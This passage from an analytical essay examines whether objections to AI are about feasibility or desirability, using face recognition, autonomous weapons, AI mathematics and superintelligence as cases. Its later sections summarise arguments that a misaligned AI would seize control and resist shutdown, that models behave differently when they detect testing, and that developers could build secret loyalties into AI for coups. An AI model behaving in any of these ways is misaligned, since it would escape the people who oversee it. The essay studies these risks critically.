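The claims in the last three rows are the hardest to answer by showing that AI has improved. Bender's example of avoided responsibility is Diella, a chatbot that Albania's prime minister declared a cabinet minister in September 2025 to decide on public contracts. Bender argues that awarding contracts almost certainly takes judgement, and that elected politicians who hand over the task are shirking their duty. Even if Diella chose contractors well, voters would have trouble holding anyone responsible for a bad choice.

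Some of the other claims are in tension. Bender says that "artificial intelligence" is not one technology but a marketing term for many unrelated ones. This helps her combine the objections, because facial recognition can be dangerously accurate while chatbots are unreliable. But it also counts against the claim that AI as a whole does not work. Her own list of things sold as AI includes programs that calculate the shapes of proteins and find good moves in Go, which work very well. Marcus had made a similar complaint about Newton, who switched between talking about AI in general and talking about language models.

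The review is strongest on the book's claims that depend on AI not working. It says that the book's account of what AI can do fits the systems of 2020, and that its authors admit to not using the technology. Bender's article, finished in January 2026, still calls AI a "parlor trick", which is hard to apply to the mathematical proofs AI systems produced later that year. Riley had written that scholars like Bender "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake". He was right that they take AI's power over people seriously, but on whether it can do what its makers say, Bender is closer to Newton's caricature than Riley acknowledged.

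The reviewer is less convincing about the harms. Showing that chatbots are useful doesn't address the complaint of a translator whose pay has fallen. The reviewer reasonably objects that the book lists AI's harms without weighing its benefits, but says little about who gets the benefits and who bears the harms.

### The danger of a bubble

Other critics think the greatest danger is financial. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute writes that the eight most valuable American companies, all heavily exposed to AI, account for nearly 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index. He reports that big technology companies were expecting to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and were borrowing more and more of it. If the companies don't recoup this money, people who have never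 used AI could lose their jobs or savings.

This is harm without success only in the sense that the investors aren't repaid. A company might borrow $10 billion for a data centre and have to repay it in four years. If its customers take eight years to find enough uses for AI, the company goes bankrupt in the fourth year, even though the technology works. It could also go bankrupt if AI works very well but competition keeps the price low. Scherer himself writes that a crash is increasingly likely even if an AI revolution only comes more slowly than markets expect.

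In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), the podcast host Jon Bateman asked Ed Zitron, one of the first writers to call AI a bubble, whether someone who believes in the bubble has to believe that "the tech sucks". Zitron said that the finances overrode everything else. He said that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion on running its models from the start of 2024 to September 2025, two or three times its revenue by his estimate. But he also said that the models had stopped getting better and that "what we're seeing today is pretty much what they're always gonna be like". The models of 2026 are better, so he was wrong about that, though not about the losses. His financial forecasts need caution too. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron said that the major technology companies were dying.

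Scherer weakens his own case in a similar way. He argues that language models are unreliable by nature and have produced no measurable gain in productivity across the economy. He cites a 2025 study in which programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI, though the tools have changed a great deal since. He also cites several studies and surveys in which the vast majority of companies saw no return on their spending on generative AI. This could mean that AI isn't much use to businesses or that they are still learning how to use it. Both possibilities should worry a lender with a loan due in 2028.

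Doctorow expects most of today's models to disappear when the investment stops, because nobody will be able to afford to run the data centres. In his *Guardian* article *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, he calls AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society". Asbestos insulated very well, though, so the comparison suits a harmful technology that works better than it suits one that fails.

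Scherer also urges politicians to reject predictions of rapid change, because accepting them lets the industry keep setting the terms of the debate. But a prediction can suit the industry and still be true. A government that fears a crash can restrict risky lending to data centres without deciding how capable AI will become.

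## What happened to objections to AI as systems improved

When an objection to a technology fails, the critic can drop their opposition or find another reason for it. The new reason can look like an excuse, and dates help to show whether it is one. A critic who gave both reasons while the first was still strong didn't invent the second to replace it. A reason that first appears later can also be sincere if it concerns something nobody could do before.

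### Face recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for guessing whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Recognising a particular person is a different task, though press coverage confuses the two, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition software.

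Face recognition software has improved enormously. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. Grother, who works at NIST, also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people. Ten algorithms picked it out when he searched with other photographs of himself, including one in full profile. He concluded that, with exceptions such as twins, a leading algorithm will always find the right person if that person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old and the new one is reasonably clear. People who opposed face recognition only because it couldn't find the right person no longer have that reason to oppose it, at least for good photographs.

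The objection that face recognition software treats some groups worse than others still applies, but to some products much more than others. It mainly concerns false positives, in which the software matches a photograph to the wrong person. In NIST's December 2025 results, one algorithm made this mistake about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to make a false match, but the rate was still roughly 60 times as high after adjusting for that. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

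Small differences in accuracy matter because a search compares one face with everyone in the database. NIST illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Chance that the software confuses two of them | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that a search for someone who isn't there returns a wrong person | About 20% | About 0.8% |
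| Searches out of 1,000 that return a wrong person | About 200 | About 8 |

In the second row, a woman is 25 times as likely as a man to match a stranger, even though both error rates look negligible. This is a feasibility objection, and engineers can answer it. NIST reports that some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, so for a critic who cares only about unequal errors, the objection depends on which algorithm the police have bought.

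Some critics now object that NIST tests with clearer photographs than the police usually have. NIST concedes that it can't reproduce every kind of bad photograph, but replies that the differences in false positives appear even in good photographs, so its tests don't hide them. The criticism is stronger for missed matches, because poor photographs make those more common.

Better face recognition software has not ended wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented American cases by March 2026. In one of them, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

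Part of the explanation is how police have used the software. An airport gate accepts a match only if the two faces are similar enough, but police systems have traditionally returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and left an officer to choose. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. A better algorithm will then find innocent people who look more like the culprit, which may make a careless officer more confident. Rules about what other evidence police need before an arrest would do more to prevent wrongful arrests in such cases than greater accuracy.

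### When accuracy is the problem

Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, describe wrongful arrests and biased errors at length in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). But they want governments to ban the police from using face recognition even if it becomes perfectly accurate, and argue that it then "might even be more dangerous because those in power will find it irresistible".

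Greater use is one way this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police use the software for 10,000 searches a year and that one search in 1,000 leads them to stop the wrong person. They stop ten innocent people a year. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000 but police run a hundred times as many searches, they stop 100 innocent people a year, even though each search is less likely to lead to a wrongful stop.

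Selinger and Hartzog worry more about people the software identifies correctly. Police reportedly used face recognition to find and arrest people who had protested over the death of Freddie Gray, a black man who died in police custody in Baltimore. People who expect this may stay away from protests or places of worship. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 and held for almost 30 hours, said that even if the software became accurate, "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database."

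These critics raised the second objection independently of the failure of the first. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, Hartzog and Selinger had already called the technology a menace to privacy. Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, agreed with their concerns and proposed controls as strict as those on nuclear waste. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, says that the risks of face surveillance to civil liberties "increase as the technology becomes more accurate". A company that corrected the errors of 2018, which Buolamwini's own research had exposed, would therefore have addressed her findings but not her organisation's concern about civil liberties.

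The case for a complete ban on face recognition still has gaps. Selinger and Hartzog conclude that there is no future in which people are better off overall with the technology, but their paper doesn't estimate how many crimes it would solve or how many missing people it would find. They also object that police can search without a warrant, but a law could require one. Hartzog's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* answers that even harmless uses get people accustomed to the technology and make mass surveillance nearly inevitable. That is a prediction about politics, which test scores can't support or refute.

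### Autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Some critics say that such a weapon can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. This is a feasibility objection if the goal is to fight within the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. Other critics raise a desirability objection, that a machine should not decide to kill anyone, however well it can tell soldiers from civilians.

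Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, answered the first objection in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and elsewhere. He argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't get angry or frightened, and because its owners can replace it, it can hold its fire where a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin did not claim that existing robots could do this, and he supported a moratorium until they could. He compared robots with human soldiers, who sometimes commit war crimes, so a robot could meet his standard and still make mistakes.

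Suppose that people kill 10 civilians per 100 attacks, and autonomous weapons kill 4. By Arkin's standard, the first objection has failed. Someone who holds the second must either accept six more civilian deaths to keep a person in charge or show that the comparison leaves something out. It may leave out responsibility, since nobody can put a machine on trial. It may also leave out how often governments would attack. If cheap and accurate weapons led them to make 300 attacks instead of 100, 12 civilians would die instead of 10. Both replies have some force, but the one about the number of attacks depends on facts that could turn out either way, while the one about responsibility would remain even if the weapons saved lives.

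### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use the company's model Claude for two purposes, although the department wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February. He raised a different kind of objection to each use.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) objects to fully autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of feasibility. Amodei wrote that today's best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the weapons needed oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today". These conditions could all change, and nothing in the statement implies that a machine should never decide to kill. Amodei thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with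 the department on making AI more reliable, but it had not accepted the offer.

Amodei objected to mass surveillance of Americans as "incompatible with democratic values". He noted that the government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for the whole population at once. The objection therefore gets stronger as AI improves. It is fairly narrow, because Amodei supported using AI for lawful intelligence work abroad.

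Many people missed the difference. Common Dreams quotes a progressive commentator who praised Anthropic for defending "two very basic and obvious principles", one against mass surveillance and the other against "autonomous killer robots". Someone who holds the second principle should regard Anthropic as a temporary ally, because that principle would still support a refusal if Claude became reliable enough and the guardrails existed, but Amodei's stated reasons would not.

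Amodei did not say what level of reliability would be enough. Paul Nitze had at least given SDI's engineers a cost test for a missile shield. Without a threshold, Anthropic could keep its objection after the evidence no longer supported it, or drop it whenever a contract became attractive enough. A published maximum error rate, perhaps set by comparison with trained soldiers, would make the position easier to check.

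The department did not defend either use. Fortune (2026) reported that it had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from decisions about targets, and that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". So the two sides were arguing largely about who should set the limits. The department had threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and to use emergency powers to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Carrying out both would be contradictory, but the government could threaten both and carry out only one. After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, according to Fortune.

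None of the older objections to autonomous weapons had clearly lapsed by then. Doubts about reliability had narrowed, since Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. The objection to letting machines decide to kill does not depend on reliability, so better models did not weaken it. The newest objection was to surveillance that combines millions of scattered records, a task that would have required far too many analysts before AI could read them.

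### Mathematics

The clearest measurements come from mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

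The last figure comes from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the group removed seven problems in June 2026, which is why the total changed, and corrected 12 others. The corrections can't explain the rise, because even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved no more than 15 of the remaining 41, or 37 per cent.

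A better reason for suspicion is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 per cent of those it had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* likewise found that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two attempts were ones OpenAI had not seen. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems it had seen.

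Open problems provide stronger evidence because they have no existing solution to leak. In May 2026, an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how water and air flow. These results ended the objection that AI could only repeat mathematics people had already done.

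A more limited feasibility objection is that AI can't yet solve whichever open problem someone chooses, at a modest price. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AIs $300 per problem to work on 68 unsolved Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. Two such solutions would have been a sensation in 2024, but can now be called a poor result. A bigger budget or a newer model may raise the score quickly, so critics shouldn't rely on this objection for long.

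### What mathematicians objected to in 2026

The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In 2024, after seeing some of the hardest problems in the first version of FrontierMath, he expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. Within two years, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved half of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Tao's forecast was about capability, though, and he had not offered it as a reason to oppose AI in mathematics.

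On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, including Peter Scholze and June Huh, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). More than 7,000 people had signed it by 18 September. The medallists accepted that AI was solving important open problems. They objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark, according to the Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026).

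The medallists argued that mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand something. A famous problem is useful because solving it usually requires a new idea, which other people then simplify and teach until students can use it. If companies reward their models only for the number of problems solved, the models may produce true statements faster than anyone can learn from them. The medallists also complained that companies had announced some solutions too hastily to credit earlier work properly. And they worried about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems that AI can now solve for them.

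Whether this is a feasibility or a desirability objection depends on the goal. If the goal is to settle open problems, the AI works, and the medallists are describing harm caused by its success. If the goal is human understanding, a proof that nobody understands is at best a partial success. Better AI could partly resolve that complaint by explaining its proofs well, but it wouldn't help a student who learns less because they saw the explanation before struggling with the problem.

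The worry about understanding is older than today's AI. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and some mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that no person could check by hand. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, drew on this history to predict that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

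Nguyen's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a proof is worthless unless one person can grasp all of it. But many people became experts during the decades they spent producing the classification, whereas an AI can produce a long proof without training anyone. The reply is also about understanding, so it does not address the complaint about credit. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, described a related problem to 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. He said that people with no mathematical training were using AI to write papers about problems they did not understand, and that the papers were often very hard to read.

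Tao therefore changed his view of what AI could do and then objected to some effects of its success, without having to abandon an earlier objection. The declaration criticises how companies choose and announce their results, which is milder than calling for a ban. Even so, not every leading mathematician agreed with it, and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

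### The people with most to lose

Younger mathematicians had more personal objections. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. 69.9 per cent said the chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

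The figure counts a fall in someone's chance of staying from 90 to 85 per cent the same as a fall from 90 to 10, so it doesn't show that 70 per cent will leave. The survey also spread through mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and her colleagues warn against treating it as rigorous data, but it is still useful evidence of which objections people were making.

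Some respondents still made the feasibility objection. One found AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and suspected that mathematicians who praised it were giving it credit for their own ideas. Another had asked for a proof of a simple lemma and received a faulty one. These reports may be accurate about a particular model, but the open problems solved that year refute the general claim. The survey had no question about AI's competence, as one respondent complained, so it can't show how many people still held this view.

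Many of the other complaints made sense only if AI was competent. Respondents had stopped discussing unfinished work because a listener might ask an AI to complete it. In one laboratory, a visiting student asked an AI to solve a problem that the group had chosen to solve by hand. Others avoided well-known conjectures because they feared spending months on something an AI would finish first. One asked how a hiring committee could tell whether a young mathematician was talented if AI could reproduce their papers, a difficulty that professors with permanent jobs don't face.

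People could hold these objections while finding AI useful. One respondent used it to work faster and on several projects at once, but wrote that "even though I get more things done now, I am much more pessimistic". The respondent thought AI was already good at the details and might soon be better at the larger questions too. The same evidence that removed this person's doubt about the technology also gave them a reason to fear it.

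Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in explaining AI's proofs. Several respondents doubted that they would enjoy this, or that anyone would pay for it on a large scale. Another expected human understanding of mathematics to decline even if AI could answer any question, because universities would fund fewer people to study it. Continued hiring of mathematicians by universities could address that objection, but better AI would not.

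## Superintelligence: impossible, uncontrollable, or unwanted even if controlled

The mathematicians of 2026 objected to AI that already existed, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Arguments about it therefore rest largely on forecasts. Some critics think nobody can build one soon, or with present methods. Others expect someone to build one but think nobody will be able to control it. Still others think it would do harm even if people controlled it completely.

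*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) grants that there are "compelling reasons to challenge both the feasibility and the desirability" of building superintelligent machines. Doubts about whether such machines could be controlled don't clearly belong to either category, and they cause much of the confusion in this debate.

### Whether anyone can build it

An OpenAI researcher who helped develop the proof-checking language Lean expects today's language models to become dangerous, but writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that they need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent and learn only superficially after training. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day needs about 20 years to get through 150 million words, whereas companies train their models on trillions. If intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into competence, the models are far behind people.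 Their high test scores may partly reflect how hard it is for tests to imitate the unfamiliar and hostile situations of the real world.

The researcher once expected language models to be limited and harmless, but no longer does. A model that learns inefficiently can still get better at steering the world, and powerful models may speed up the research that produces their successors. Events in 2026 support this view, since language models solved famous open problems in mathematics without first learning as efficiently as people do. But this success is weaker evidence about tasks such as setting foreign policy. A computer can check a proof, which makes it easy to reward a model for a correct one, but nobody can check a foreign policy so quickly.

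An objection to present methods can also fail suddenly, as the objection to the hydrogen bomb did in 1951. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects from the company's internal results that AI will start improving itself within a few years. Pachocki can see evidence that outsiders can't, though OpenAI benefits when investors believe such forecasts.

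In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, they write, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. In August 2025 they could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Go does suggest that the human level is not a special barrier. But a Go program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules, and an AI learning diplomacy can't practice that way.

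Other critics think the concept of superintelligence is confused. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". Brock adds that two AI researchers later collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed, and concludes that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If Brock is right, "far more intelligent than people" may have no precise meaning.

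A forecast of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a ban, describes a system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. People could check that one task at a time without agreeing on what intelligence is, just as they can see that a chess program beats every grandmaster.

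In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, but they put more weight on how slowly organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The mathematical results don't refute this, since they measure what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The essay is less reassuring about AI research itself, because a company that uses its own models to build better ones does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt anything.

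### Whether anyone can control it

The best-known argument that nobody could control a superintelligence is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern model until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy, but they now sweeten their drinks with chemicals that provide none.

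Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a powerful AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to take control from people and resist shutdown. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, counts 14 versions of this argument from 12 speakers. Four speakers argued that an AI more intelligent than people could predict and exploit them, so people could not negotiate with it.

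Bensinger and his colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". They doubt present methods but do not claim that control is impossible in principle. A better method could answer their objection, but it would be hard to confirm that it worked. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a common view that switching on a misaligned superintelligence is irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. On that view, the method would have to work the first time, like the software for Reagan's missile shield.

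Parnas had complained that nobody could test missile defence software realistically. The OpenAI researcher's main worry is similar. Models increasingly detect when people are watching them, so their behaviour in a test reveals little about what they would do unobserved. In one respect this is worse, since missile defence software would not change its behaviour in order to pass a test.

Researchers who are more hopeful about alignment have questioned the comparison with evolution. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI is easy to control" (2023) that evolution could not inspect a brain or correct one bad habit, whereas developers can read and change every number in a network. Developers can also put the same model through the same situation thousands of times. These are real advantages, although developers can read every number without knowing what most of them do.

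*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes how researchers might solve the technical problem. They would first train an AI to follow instructions in situations where it could not do serious damage, and make sure it was not pretending. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until they had good reason to trust it in dangerous ones. This route is plausible, but checking for pretending gets harder when models can recognise a test.

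People who build these systems have not been very reassuring about progress so far. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes Pachocki as saying in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that in the same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. These are personal estimates, but both know the methods well and have no obvious motive to disparage them.

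### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that alignment would not be enough. He says people control an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for her staff, or ten working weeks. If she spends an hour on a decision, they get through more than a week of work.

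In *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) explains that even loyal staff would develop well-meaning ways to work around her so that the company could keep moving. He finds this "quite persuasive" and thinks Aguirre's warnings are getting harder to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others predicted years ago have appeared in real systems.

The comparison leaves out some advantages people have over machines. The owners of an AI can slow it down or restore an earlier version of it, which a chief executive can't do with her staff. They can also use other AIs to monitor it. Aguirre's reply to the idea of slowing it down is that competition pushes companies to delegate more, so a cautious company may lose to one that lets its AI run at full speed. People would also need some way to know that the monitoring AIs were trustworthy.

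Aguirre calls control "essentially unattainable" but allows that it might be possible in theory. Developers would have to expand a system's abilities gradually and prove mathematically that it behaved as specified, which he says would require reversing current priorities almost completely. They would also face Parnas's difficulty with specifications, since nobody has stated exactly what people want from a superintelligence.

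Whether his argument shows that the project fails depends on the project's goal. If the staff always did what the chief executive would have wanted, she might be happy with the results despite having little say in them. Someone whose goal is good outcomes could accept that, but not someone who wants people to keep control of the future, which OpenAI now states as a goal. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control".

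### Why better AI makes the control objection stronger

People may call safe superintelligence infeasible either because they think nobody can build a superintelligence or because they think nobody can control one. A more capable model is evidence against only the first objection, while people who hold the second will see it as a sign that the danger is closer.

A project to build a superintelligence that people control can fail because nobody manages to build a superintelligence at all, which wastes money but does little other harm. It can also fail because someone builds one and loses control of it. "It can't be controlled" is therefore both a feasibility objection to the goal and a reason not to build any superintelligence.

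The formula from the hydrogen bomb example was EV = pS + (1 − p)F − K. Let b be the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and c the chance that people control it if so. The chance of success, p, is then b × c. If a controlled superintelligence is worth S and an uncontrolled one does harm U, then

EV = b[cS − (1 − c)U] − K

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S = 100, U = 400 and K = 10. As capability grows, b rises. Control does not improve in the middle column of the table, while in the right-hand column c rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9.

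| Chance that someone builds it, b | EV if c stays at 0.5 | EV if c rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −25 | −25 |
| 0.5 | −85 | −35 |
| 0.9 | −145 | +35 |

In the middle column, the chance of success rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but the project becomes a much worse bet. The hydrogen bomb example kept F, the value of failure, fixed at −20. Here F falls from about −21 to about −327, because failure increasingly means losing control of a superintelligence rather than just failing to build one.

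With these numbers, the expression in brackets is positive only when c is above 0.8, so advances in capability lower EV until c passes that level and raise it afterwards. Even in the right-hand column, EV falls at first because a 70 per cent chance of control is below the threshold. Control research therefore has to raise c above 0.8 before capability research makes superintelligence likely.

The threshold depends on how bad a loss of control would be. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit of success, c has to exceed 0.99. Someone willing to accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control must believe that the harm would be less than nine times the benefit. People who agree on every technical question can therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead.

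### Power in too few hands

Suppose that researchers solve the problem of control. Someone then has to do the controlling.

People who want to seize a country have always needed help from soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak the plan or stay at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing their work. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys. A few people at a leading company could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner makes each of these plans easier.

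*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If the AI is misaligned, it may take over. If a few people control it, they gain more power than anyone has ever had, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power. SDI's critics had posed a dilemma of the same form.

Franzen accepts only the second danger, that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. He worries less about AI killing everyone. His position is coherent, and the danger he describes doesn't require superintelligence. But ranking misuse higher is a poor reason to stop worrying about extinction.

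OpenAI's answer is that it wants to empower people broadly and that a future in which many people hold power would be safer. Spreading power would help prevent a coup, but it would also put powerful systems within reach of terrorists. Davidson and his colleagues suggested more specific protections, such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no small group has sole access. An AI that refuses some of its owner's orders is less completely under the owner's control, so developers would have to decide in advance which orders it should disobey and who could change that list.

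For someone who thinks a controlled superintelligence would still do harm, S might be −50. With the other numbers unchanged and b = 0.9, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 improves EV from −212.5 to −86.5, because a dictatorship is less bad than extinction. But even perfect control would not make EV positive. Progress on control may do net harm if it persuades people to build the machine. If b rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as c rises from 0.5 to 0.9, EV falls from −32.5 to −86.5.

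An AI-enabled coup and a loss of control over AI could both happen, one after the other. A person who relied on AI to seize power would need to control it at first, but would also have to trust it with weapons and police, and would no longer have loyal humans to keep it in check. Their control might last long enough for them to take power and then fail.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns the United States that it might lose a race to build superintelligence, that the race might destabilise the nuclear balance, and that everyone might lose control of the result. The nuclear danger could arise even if nobody succeeds in building superintelligence. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may put its nuclear forces on higher alert years before anyone knows whether the rival can build one, just as Soviet planners had to prepare for an American missile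 shield they doubted would work.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a coup or a rebellion. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives and small improvements in AI could cause this, even if no AI is hostile. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, they need people less and have less reason to respond to what people want.

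Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, so it loses money when its citizens are sick or badly educated. If AI takes over most jobs and the government instead gets 80 per cent of its revenue from a few AI companies, it loses far more by displeasing those companies than by neglecting a school. Voters end up with less influence, even if every minister and AI system does exactly what somebody asked.

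A government can keep serving its citizens even when it depends on them less, as Norway's has. Norway has drawn great wealth from oil since the 1970s and has stayed democratic and generous to its people. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and it still needed its people to run the country.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in these gradual scenarios that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society with failing institutions might not keep all of them going. An economic collapse could stop the process early, but the collapse would be harmful and would not by itself restore the influence people had already lost.

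Gradual disempowerment is a desirability objection if "controlled" means that each AI obeys its owner. It is a feasibility objection if the goal is for humanity to control its own future, because obedient AIs would not be enough to achieve that. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could avoid disempowerment and still enjoy many of AI's benefits, but only with substantial effort, including international coordination and research that hardly exists yet.

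### Wrongs to the AI itself

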